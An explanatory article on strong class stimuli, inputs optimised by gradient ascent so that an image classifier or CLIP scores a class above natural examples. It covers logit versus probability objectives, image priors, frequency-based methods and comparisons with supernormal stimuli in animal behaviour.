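# Strong class stimuli: inputs optimised to typify a class, and what they show about a neural network

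## What is a strong stimulus of a class?

A strong stimulus of a class is an input, usually an image, optimised until a neural network gives that class a very high score, typically higher than it gives natural members of the class. A strong stimulus for "goldfish", for example, gets a higher goldfish score than photographs of goldfish do. Some authors call this a superstimulus. Researchers make these images to learn which visual features a network associates with a class. They use a similar method to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them.

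Most of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one score for each label on a fixed list. Two collections of labelled pictures come up often. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Images as points, classifiers as functions

A digital image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 rows of 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) treats an image as one point in the cube [0,1]^D, where D is the number of pixel values and each coordinate is a pixel value between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest). The cube contains every possible picture of that size. Photographs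 make up a vanishingly small part of it, and nearly all the rest looks like television static.

A classifier is a function f from this cube to a list of scores, one per class. The raw score of class c for image x, written f_c(x), is its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

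where the sum runs over all classes j. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 5 for goldfish, 3 for carrot and 0 for teapot. The class probabilities are then 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits changes none of these percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences. Raising the goldfish logit alone from 5 to 50 moves the goldfish probability from 87.6% to just short of 100%, where it has almost nowhere left to go. So a class probability compares a class with its rivals and has a ceiling, while a logit has no ceiling and can rise even when a rival's logit rises faster.

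The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs for which that class has the highest logit. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where the two logits are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Because this is one equation in 3,072 unknowns, the boundary is normally a surface of 3,071 dimensions, which can't be drawn. The paper therefore shows cross-sections. To make one, Paiton and colleagues start from a photograph, choose two directions in the cube, and colour each point of the resulting plane by the class the network assigns it. A cross-section preserves distances within its plane, whereas the more common projection onto two dimensions can put distant images on the same spot.

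A classifier's boundaries, together with the class on each side, determine the label of every image, but not how high the scores rise inside a region. Strong stimuli depend on those scores. Paiton and colleagues say the boundaries describe a classifier completely, which is true of its labels but not its scores. Here, "decision space" means both the regions and the scores inside them.

Increasing a logit by gradient ascent requires its gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of D numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute it in a single backward pass. Training uses the same calculation but differentiates with respect to the weights while the images stay fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*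 (2025) instead changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

A simple linear scorer multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, whatever the image. Climbing this gradient leads to the highest-scoring image, in which every pixel value with a positive weight is 1 and every one with a negative weight is 0. This image is a harsh pattern of saturated colours that no camera would record, whatever photographs the weights were learned from. Deep networks are far from linear, but their highest-scoring images can also be very unlike any photograph.

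### Exaggerated eggs

Biologists call an object that draws a stronger response than the real thing a supernormal stimulus. The idea is older than neural networks of this kind. According to the Nobel Foundation's page *Nikolaas Tinbergen*, the Dutch biologist discovered at the end of the 1930s that birds preferred to brood eggs with exaggerated size, spots and colour. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of jellyfish lures, describes two other classic results. Herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a dummy beak with an exaggerated red spot than to a lifelike one, and adult birds preferred to sit on a huge cube-shaped "egg".

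Only some exaggerations strengthen a response. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, decorated about two hundred dummy eggs and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared little about dots or colour but went to great lengths to retrieve a big egg. They disliked square eggs unless the corners were rounded off, which is slightly at odds with the story of the cube. The pattern of successes and failures separates the properties that drive the response from those that merely accompany an egg. Researchers hope that strong stimuli will help them make the same distinction for a network.

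An animal may respond most strongly to something that neither it nor its ancestors ever met, and one family of explanations attributes this to how recognition works. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, argued that any mechanism for recognising signals inevitably has response biases, and that these may suffice to explain the evolution of exaggerated ornaments. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a later review, describes how such a bias can arise from learning to discriminate. In what psychologists call peak shift, an animal trained to respond to one stimulus and ignore another may respond most strongly to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. In other cases, the response keeps rising as the stimulus becomes more exaggerated.

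A classifier also learns by discrimination, so the analogy with peak shift in animals has some basis. But it is weak evidence on its own, because very simple network models may respond to exaggeration in ways that only superficially resemble peak shift.

Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, applied the word superstimulus to images optimised for a network. In this essay about art, Evans asks whether networks trained only on photographs can produce something like stylised pictures. The main example is feature visualisation, which means synthesising an image that maximises the activity of a chosen part of a network, such as an internal unit or the output for one class. For a class, Evans seeks the image x that maximises the network's probability for that class, by following the derivative of that probability with respect to the pixels. Evans compares the results to the dummies used in animal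 research because they are simplified, lie outside the range of the training photographs and cause intense activation. An image has what Evans calls the "superstimulus property" if it causes higher activation than training images do.

Such an image won't necessarily resemble the class. Evans calls it surprising that images optimised for "dog", "bird" and "insect" on a robust network look like animals at all. A robust network is trained on adversarial examples, so that small changes to the input rarely alter its answer, but this training only required it to tell the animals apart. A person can tell a zebra from a horse by the stripes without being able to draw either.

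### Relative activation

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, turn Evans's criterion into a measurement. They define the relative activation of an optimised image as its activation divided by the highest activation produced by any of the 1,431,167 natural images in their ImageNet collection. They call an image with a relative activation above 1 a super stimulus. For output units, they use the logit, which is the activation before the softmax. Class probabilities would not work, because if a photograph already reaches 99.9%, the ratio can barely exceed 1.

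Xiao and Kreiman's example is the output unit for "goldfish" in CaffeNet, a lightly modified version of the early image classifier AlexNet. The ImageNet photograph that activated the unit most, a picture of a goldfish, gave 40.55. The optimised image gave 72.42, so its relative activation is 72.42 / 40.55, or about 1.8. Xiao and Kreiman wanted a search method that would also work on living neurons, whose gradients nobody can compute, so they used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. They ran it for 500 generations of 20 images each and kept the best image from the last generation. The definition does not depend on the search method. They also report super stimuli for the vast majority of the units they tried, in seven networks and in early, middle and late layers as well as the outputs.

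The figure of 1.8 depends on the size of the photograph collection. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), the later version of the work, also reports the highest activation among 10,000 randomly drawn photographs, which was 30.67. With that smaller sample, the ratio for the same optimised image would have been 2.4. The highest activation in a sample kept growing with sample size, but slowly, roughly with its logarithm. A few million more photographs would therefore probably lower the ratio somewhat, but it would take a very large collection to close the gap by chance. The numerator is also uncertain, because the search finds a high activation but doesn't prove that it is the highest possible.

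The size of a relative activation also depends partly on the arbitrary zero point of a network's scores. Because of the softmax, adding 100 to every logit of CaffeNet would leave all its class probabilities unchanged, but it would lower the goldfish ratio from 1.8 to 172.42 / 140.55, or about 1.2. Comparing sizes between networks is therefore risky. Checking whether the ratio exceeds 1 is safer, because a shift that leaves both scores positive cannot change which of them is larger. Even then, the ratio does not take the other classes into account. An image could in principle have a record goldfish logit and a still higher logit for another class, in which case it would not lie in the goldfish region.

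The term is often used more loosely. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for TRIBE v2, a network that predicts human brain activity, targeting the predicted response of an area that reacts to faces. Their image reached 0.34, roughly four times the 0.08 reached by a photograph of a face. This "four times" is a weaker claim than Xiao and Kreiman's 1.8, because the comparison is with one portrait rather than the best of a million, and because zero on the scale is an average level of activity. Bladon and Bent describe such images as "adversarial super-stimuli rather than canonical exemplars".

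### Three senses of "typical"

The network gives the optimised goldfish image a higher goldfish score than any goldfish image in ImageNet. Whether it is also more typical of goldfish depends on what "typical" means. The most typical input could be the highest-scoring input, the x with the largest f_c(x); the central input, the one nearest to the average of the class; or the most probable input, the kind of picture that turns up most often among real members of the class.

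Even the central input and the most probable input can differ. If half of all cats were black and half white, the average cat would be grey, though no actual cat would be. The centre also depends on the space in which one takes the average. The pixel-by-pixel average of many dog photographs is a brownish blur, while an average over features such as ear length and snout shape might describe a plausible dog.

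Psychologists have mostly studied typicality as a judgement about existing members of a category. *The Typicality Ranking Task* gives the example of a pigeon as a typical bird and a penguin as an atypical one. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested the hypothesis that the most prototypical members share the most attributes with other members of their category and the fewest with other categories. They asked people to list the attributes of objects that others had already rated for typicality, and found that these patterns of shared attributes correlated highly with the ratings. On this account, a typical member is both close to the centre of its category and distinct from neighbouring categories. Training a classifier rewards distinctness directly, but rewards centrality only so far as it helps to separate the classes.

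Contrast with other concepts can pull a concept away from its centre. In *Conceptual interrelatedness and caricatures*, Goldstone, Steyvers and Rogosky distinguish interrelated concepts, which other concepts help to characterise, from isolated ones. A class in a softmax classifier is clearly interrelated. The strong stimulus for "goldfish" would probably change if the list of labels gained several other orange fish, even if the goldfish photographs in the training set stayed the same.

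Caricature is the familiar human case. A caricature exaggerates a face's differences from the average face, so it lies further from the centre of all faces than the true likeness does, and it is not a probable photograph of anyone. Yet caricaturing improves recognition by both people and deep networks, as the studies collected in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* found. A category-learning experiment, *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, separates response from typicality more directly. Participants were most accurate at sorting the test items they themselves rated least typical of the category, apparently because they had learned a rule of the form "more of this means category A".

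People sometimes call an extreme example the best one. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* describes both typicality by central tendency and typicality by ideals, the second of which matters for categories that serve a goal. For example, the best food for a strict diet has almost no calories, even though few foods are like that. A strong stimulus is more like an ideal in this sense than like Rosch's pigeon.

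A small calculation shows that the highest score can leave the other two behind even when the classifier makes no mistake. Let two equally common species of fish have bell-shaped distributions of length with a standard deviation of 1 cm, one centred on 9 cm and the other on 11 cm. For a fish of length x, the best possible classifier gives the larger species a logit lead of 2(x − 10). At 11 cm, which is both the centre and the most probable length of the larger species, its class probability is 88%. At 14 cm it is 99.97%, although fish of that length are about ninety times rarer in the larger species than fish of 11 cm. The probability goes on rising for lengths that no fish has ever had. Bayes' rule gives the general reason:

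p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / p(x)

The class probability on the left is high wherever x is much more common in class c than in the other classes, even if x is extremely rare in all of them. A trained network's scores are also unconstrained over most of the cube, because training evaluates them only on the images in the dataset.

The gap is easy to measure in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. Salvatore and colleagues report that natural images typically score about 0.3 against a plain description such as "an image of a cat", and that white noise scores about 0.25. They optimised images for a description and accepted only those that scored at least 0.6. That is about 0.3 or more above a typical natural image, which itself scores only about 0.05 above white noise.

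## How does gradient ascent on the input produce one?

Gradient ascent starts from an image and changes its pixels a little at a time, in the direction that raises the chosen class's score fastest. Researchers often call this method activation maximisation.

### The loop

1. Choose a class c and a score S_c for it, for example its logit.
2. Choose a starting image x_0, such as random noise, a uniform grey or a photograph.
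3. Run the network forwards to get the score of the current image, and backwards to get the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Bring the pixel values back into the legal range, usually by setting those above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the score passes a threshold, when it no longer rises, or after a fixed number of rounds.

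Steps 3 to 5 make up the update rule:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + η ∇S_c(x_t))

Here ∇S_c(x_t) is the gradient at the current image, η is the step size, and "clip" is the return to the legal range.

*Optimizing inputs*, a course handout by Fleuret, uses about a dozen lines of code to raise the "paper towel" logit of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. The code starts from faint noise and takes 250 steps. It also subtracts a penalty for fine detail. This penalty is an image prior, a constraint that keeps the result closer to natural images. Most published strong stimuli depend on some such prior, because plain ascent usually produces something close to noise.

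The choice of step size trades success rate against image quality. In the university lecture *Gradient Ascent*, Athitsos started from 24 photographs and pushed each towards 11 wrong classes in turn, with at most 200 steps per attempt. Steps of length 1 gave the intended label in 239 of the 264 cases. Steps of length 10 succeeded in 259, but the images were noisier and further from the photographs.

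Some programs skip step 5 and repair the image at the end. Athitsos saves the finished image to a file, which forces its values into the legal range, then reloads it and runs the network again, because the repair changes the image and the network may no longer give it the same label.

### Erhan and Simonyan

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method for units inside a network rather than for classes. A unit is one of the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Erhan and colleagues searched for the image of a fixed length that activates a unit most, where length means the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values. Looking for the training images that activate the unit most would have left it unclear how many to keep and what they have in common. They worked with handwritten digits and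 with patches of natural images only 12 pixels wide. They started from random pixels, followed the gradient, rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the training examples, and stopped when the activation was barely rising.

They also tried keeping the digit images' pixels between 0 and 1, and got worse results. The choice of limit matters even for the linear scorer of the previous section. Its highest-scoring image within the pixel range was all 0s and 1s. If the length is fixed instead, the highest-scoring image is proportional to the weights, so a pixel with a small weight gets only a faint mark.

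Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to the classes of a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. They looked for the image that maximises

S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S_c is the logit, ‖x‖ is the length of the image and λ sets the price of length. For a linear scorer with weights w, the gradient of this expression is w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/2λ, so the answer is again proportional to the weights. A deep network has no such formula, and one has to climb. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. Their network took its inputs with the average training picture subtracted, so zeros stood for that average, and they added it back at the end. The resulting images often combined several aspects of a class in one picture.

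### Which score to climb

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class's logit rather than its probability because they wanted the optimisation to concentrate on that class. The probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

A classifier with two input features makes the difference visible. Let a stand for fur and b for a long snout, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and let the logits be

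dog = 2a + b  
cat = 2a − b

Fur counts equally for both animals. A long snout counts for dog and against cat.

The gradient of the dog logit is (2, 1) everywhere. With a step size of 0.5, the first step moves the input from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5). The second step would move it to (2, 1), but clipping changes this to (1, 1), where the ascent ends.

The gradient of a class probability p_c is

∇p_c = p_c (∇f_c − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j)

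The bracket is the gradient of the class's own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. At (0, 0) each animal has a probability of 0.5, so the average of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is (2, 0). The bracket is therefore (0, 1), and the gradient is (0, 0.5). The gradient's fur component is zero at this step and every later one.

| Step | Logit ascent (a, b) | Dog probability | Probability ascent (a, b) | Dog probability |
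|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.73 | (0, 0.25) | 0.62 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.88 | (0, 0.48) | 0.73 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.88 | (0, 0.68) | 0.80 |
| 6 | (1, 1) | 0.88 | (0, 1) | 0.88 |

Both runs end with a dog probability of about 0.88. Logit ascent produces a furry animal with a long snout, while probability ascent produces a long snout without fur. The objective therefore determines whether the result is a typical example of the class or a collection of the features that distinguish the class from other classes.

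Because logit ascent also adds what the class shares with its rivals, it can raise a rival's score. In the example, the cat logit goes from 0 to 1.5 in the first step. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, says that an image optimised for the logit of "hartebeest" is likely to excite the output for "impala", a similar antelope, as well. In a real network, the rival may even end up with the highest logit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) includes two images optimised for "grocery store" that showed rows of produce, and the network classified them as "custard apple" and "fig". It is therefore worth checking at the end of the ascent that the intended class has the highest logit.

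A more serious objection to logits is that adding any one function of the image to all of them leaves every class probability unchanged, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The term 2a in the example is such a function. Without it, the logits are b for dog and −b for cat, the probabilities are the same, and logit ascent from (0, 0) ends at (0, 1), with no fur. Subtracting 4a from both of the original logits would make fur count against dog. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly favour any of these versions. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, make the same point about methods that measure how much each part of an input contributes to a decision, and they generally recommend using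 probabilities for those methods.

If the shared part of the logits is arbitrary, it is surprising that logit ascent produces structured images. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what its classes look like. We can treat exp(f_c(x)) as proportional to the probability density of image x in class c. The gradient of the logit is then the gradient of the log density, and logit ascent moves the input towards the images that are most probable under the implicit model.

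They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained an ordinary network, one with an added training term that pulled its implicit density towards the real images, and one with a term that pushed it away. They then ran logit ascent on each network. A separately trained classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the network with the better density and 16% from the one with the worse density. Yet the last network classified 75% of test images correctly, against 78% for the ordinary one, so networks with similar accuracy can give very different exemplars. Even the ordinary network's implicit density was poor, since it was higher for images with added noise than for the clean originals.

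A probability objective shows better how a network decides between classes. A logit objective can show more of the class, but only to the extent that the network has learned more than it needed for that decision.

Most practitioners still maximise logits rather than probabilities, because the images look better. Simonyan and colleagues tried probabilities and found the results less visually prominent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report the same experience in *Feature Visualization*. The documentation for the Xplique toolkit, on a page also called *Feature Visualization*, recommends removing the softmax before optimising.

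Suppressed rivals are the standard explanation, but the cause may be more mundane. The factor p_c in front of the bracket is tiny while the class is improbable. In a network with 1,000 classes, a noise image might start with a probability of 0.001, which makes the gradient a thousandth of what it would be without that factor. Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, therefore climb the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is the bracket alone:

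∇ log p_c = ∇f_c − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

The logarithm has its maxima in the same places as the probability, so in the example it also leads to (0, 1), but in four steps instead of six. Nguyen and colleagues found that it worked well in a system with a strong learned image prior. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent reformulation and saw no gain over raw probabilities. This may be because they used the Adam optimiser, which divides each pixel's gradient by its recent size and so largely cancels a common factor such as p_c. The remaining difference in image quality would then come from the rival classes, but none of these works separates the two causes with a controlled comparison.

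A fourth kind of score comes from models such as CLIP, which converts an image and a written description into two lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between them. To make a strong stimulus for "an image of a cat", we hold the description fixed and follow the gradient of the cosine with respect to the pixels. The score doesn't depend on other descriptions, so an image can move closer to "cat" and "dog" at the same time. This is also true of logits, but the cosine cannot exceed 1, while a logit can.

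One can also optimise an image until a captioning network produces a chosen sentence. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues did this for "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches with no bird. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

### Where the ascent starts

The gradient describes only how small changes to the current image affect the score, so the result of ascent can depend on the starting image. Suppose a pepper detector has the score (r − g)², where r and g are the amounts of red and green in the picture, each between 0 and 1. The score is high for a red pepper or a green one and low for a mixture. From r = 0.6 and g = 0.4, ascent adds red and removes green until it reaches (1, 0). From (0.4, 0.6), it reaches (0, 1). Both end points are local maxima, meaning that no small change raises the score. A linear score over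 the same range has only one local maximum, but a deep network has to accept different-looking members of a class, and its score can have many.

The effect of the starting image varies in practice. Erhan and colleagues ran their ascent from nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. When they used patches 20 pixels wide instead of 12, the runs ended in different patterns. For large ImageNet networks, random starts often lead to similar images, according to the survey. This is limited evidence of a single maximum, because all noise images are alike in the ways that affect a network's response, so the starts may lie close together.

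Ascent also leaves the input unchanged in any direction where the score is flat. In the dog example, probability ascent from (0.7, 0) ends at (0.7, 1), with the fur unchanged. Every point with b = 1 is an equally good maximum, and the starting point alone determines which one the ascent reaches. For the same reason, ascent from a photograph can leave most of the photograph unchanged. A feature in the final image is evidence about the network only if the ascent produced it, which is easy to check by comparing the final image with the starting one.

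### When it stops

Athitsos's program stops once the target class reaches a set probability, 0.99 by default. Stopping this early keeps the image near the photograph but reveals little about how high the logit could go. Strong stimuli are more often made with a fixed number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses 1,000 for all four of its networks, and Olah and colleagues use 2,560. They add that the score seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so even these runs have not reached a maximum.

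Stopping early also changes the content of the image. After one step of logit ascent in the dog example, the fur is complete but the snout is only half complete, because the gradient is steeper for fur. A short run therefore exaggerates the features that the score is most sensitive to.

Some researchers choose the stopping point by eye. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, tried random combinations of step count, step size and penalty and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. Choosing by appearance is reasonable if the aim is a picture people can interpret, but it favours images that match what people already expect of the class.

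### Several exemplars of one class

A single image can mislead about a class with several typical appearances. Olah and colleagues optimise a group of images together and add a diversity term, which rises as the images become less alike. For each image they take the responses of one layer of the network and compute a table G, called a Gram matrix. Its entry G_ij multiplies the responses of feature detectors i and j at each position and adds up the products over all positions. The table records which features occur together but not where, so it describes texture and style more than layout. The diversity term for the group is

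C = −Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} cos(G_m, G_n)

where m and n run over the images and the cosine treats each table as one long list of numbers. For two images C is −2 if their tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The ascent then climbs the sum of the images' scores plus a multiple of C.

Olah and colleagues demonstrate the diversity term on internal units, but it works the same way with a class score. An ordinary optimised image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some images optimised with the diversity term had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead. The photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, supported this interpretation. However, the term can also introduce unrelated details, and it may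 divide a category unnaturally, for instance by blending kinds of ball that a person would keep apart.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gets its variety from the starting images. For each class, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters by the activity they caused late in the network. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started one ascent from each average. For "bell pepper", the results included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", the ascents produced both the rows of seats inside and the façade at night.

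These divisions follow the training photographs, so they are more natural than those a diversity term imposes. But the researchers choose the number of clusters, and the method can only find appearances that the photographs contain. Some of the variety may also be left over from the averages, since ascent preserves whatever the score doesn't depend on.

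## Why does plain ascent give noise, and what makes the result recognisable?

Plain gradient ascent on a standard classifier usually produces a fine-grained pattern that looks like television static. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues show an example in which ascent starts from random pixels and increases CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. CaffeNet classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured noise.

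### Many images, one score

A very large number of images share any given score. Requiring a goldfish logit of exactly 60 normally removes only one of the cube's 150,528 dimensions, just as the condition that defines a decision boundary does. Fixing more of the network's outputs hardly narrows the choice. CLIP reduces an image of this size to 512 numbers, and an image that must match all 512 can still vary in about 150,000 dimensions. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, describe the images that share one CLIP output as a region containing both readable pictures and noise-like patterns. Because photographs take up so little of the cube, most images in such a region probably show nothing recognisable.

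But ascent doesn't pick from this region at random, so the numbers explain only part of the result. The gradient also treats every pixel separately, so a fine pattern can raise the score without thousands of pixels changing together, as they must to draw a pepper.

The design of many networks also favours fine patterns. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, often skipping positions to save computation. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions and pixels 2, 4 and 6 under only one, so the gradient tends to alternate between strong and weak. In two dimensions, this produces a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues describe the effect in *Feature Visualization*, but add that they do not fully understand why the noise forms. Tuning the step size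 did not remove the noise. Long runs brought out some of what the network detects, but noise still dominated the images.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Rearranged and in logarithms, it reads

log p(x | c) = log p(c | x) + log p(x) − log p(c)

The left side is high for images that are common among real members of the class. The classifier supplies only the first term on the right. The last term is the same for every image, and the middle one, the probability of the image regardless of class, has to come from somewhere else. An image prior is a stand-in for it. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues accordingly writes each step of the ascent as

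x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∇ log p(c | x_t) + ε₂ ∇ log p(x_t) + noise

where ε₁ sets the weight of the classifier, ε₂ sets the weight of the prior, and a little random noise adds variety. Plain ascent has ε₂ = 0, which amounts to treating every image in the cube as equally likely. The penalty λ‖x‖² that Simonyan and colleagues used amounts to a bell-shaped distribution around the average training picture. Few of the priors in use come from an explicit formula for p(x). Most are practical devices that researchers keep because the pictures improve. Adversarial training, which changes the network rather than the image, is another route to recognisable results.

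### Smoothing and shaking

The simplest priors penalise differences between adjacent pixels. A common one, total variation, sums the squared differences. In a row of eight pixels, the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ... contains seven differences of 1, so its penalty is 7. A sharp edge, with four 0s followed by four 1s, has a penalty of 1. A gradual ramp from 0 to 1 in seven equal steps has a penalty of 7 × (1/7)², or 1/7. The penalty therefore suppresses static, but it also favours a blurred transition over a sharp edge. Blurring the image slightly after every step has the same drawback. Some researchers instead use a bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour and preserves edges.

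In a second family of priors, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so that ascent raises the average score over many slightly different views. Shifting a one-pixel checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so the gradients from the two views largely cancel. The same shift hardly changes a picture of a pepper. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels. This assumes only that an object's class doesn't depend on its exact position, size or angle.

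Both families mainly improve small areas of the picture. An image optimised for "bell pepper" with such priors may show several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. The picture alone doesn't show why. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, which is enough to identify the class. Or it may have learned the whole pepper, but adding another patch of skin is easier by pixel-by-pixel ascent than assembling a whole pepper.

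### Working in frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a frequency (how fine it is), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). In photographs, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise the waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that every frequency has equal energy in natural images. They also separate the colour channels, which rise and fall together in photographs.

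The scaling changes the speed of ascent at each frequency. Suppose a wave's natural magnitude is s, and the program sets its actual magnitude to s times z and adjusts z. The gradient with respect to z is s times the ordinary gradient, and a change in z changes the wave's magnitude by s times as much, so the magnitude changes s² times as fast as in plain ascent. If s falls as 1/f, a wave with 100 times the frequency grows 10,000 times more slowly for the same gradient.

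The scaling doesn't rule out any image or move any maximum. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the ascent or also steers it towards different maxima, but they found less fine noise when they used it without any other prior.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that slowing the fine waves was not enough for newer networks. They optimised an image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The images had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet and lets ascent change only the phases. They chose this split because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random alterations, cropping and added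 noise.

To test whether the images help people, Fel and colleagues showed participants images optimised for a class, then two copies of one photograph with different parts covered. Participants had to say which copy would activate the class output more. Of the 174 participants, those who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images made by the older frequency method. The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing no optimised images.

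A more natural image is a weaker stimulus. With all its components, MACO reached an average logit of 5.12 on one transformer. Without the random crops, the added noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, it reached 11.7, but the images looked much less like photographs. An image made under a strict prior may therefore score no higher than the best natural examples, so someone who wants a strong stimulus has to compare their scores.

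### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker's method makes readable pictures from CLIP without a trained image generator. It writes the image as a sum of components at different resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Here each component P_r is a picture of r by r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and "resize" enlarges each component to 224 by 224. The 1×1 component is a single colour spread over the whole image, the 2×2 component has four values per colour channel, and the 224×224 component controls individual pixels. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the result always has valid pixel values. Ascent changes all the components together.

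This decomposition changes the direction of ascent but excludes almost no images, because the largest component could produce practically any picture by itself. Consider a row of four pixels with components of one, two and four entries, and ignore the tanh. If the gradient is +1 at every pixel, each entry of the finest component gains 1. Each entry of the middle component controls two pixels and gains 2, and the single coarse entry gains 4, so every pixel rises by 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. If the gradient is +1, +1, −1, −1, the coarse entry gains nothing and the pixels move by 3. If it alternates between +1 and −1, only the finest component changes and the pixels move by 1. Broad patterns therefore grow faster than fine ones, much as with Olah and colleagues' scaled waves.

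Fort and Whitaker take 100 steps of plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.2. At each step they average the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each with added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels in each direction. They optimise a picture 336 pixels wide and keep the central 224, so the shifts never run off the edge. They also average over three CLIP models, although one is enough. Some CLIP models made particularly poor images, for no obvious reason.

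Fort and Whitaker ran an ablation, removing parts of their method to see what each contributes. Direct ascent on the pixels gave a noise-like pattern. With the altered copies and the three models, some structure appeared, but the picture was not coherent. Adding the sum of resolutions produced a coherent image. They report that neither the alterations nor the resolutions are enough alone. They show example pictures but do not measure a success rate.

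In natural images, power falls roughly as 1/f² with spatial frequency f, so waves twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. The optimised images follow nearly the same rule, which Fort and Whitaker also take as evidence that their prior guides the ascent to natural-looking solutions. But the decomposition could produce this spectrum almost by itself. Each entry of component r sums the gradient over about (224/r)² pixels, and the component can only represent waves of frequency up to about r/2. A wave of frequency f therefore gets contributions from all sizes r from 2f to 224. The sum of (224/r)² over these sizes is roughly proportional to 1/f for all but the finest waves. If CLIP's gradient were equally strong at every frequency, the first step would already give magnitudes that fall as 1/f and power that falls as 1/f². The spectrum is therefore weak evidence about what CLIP has learned.

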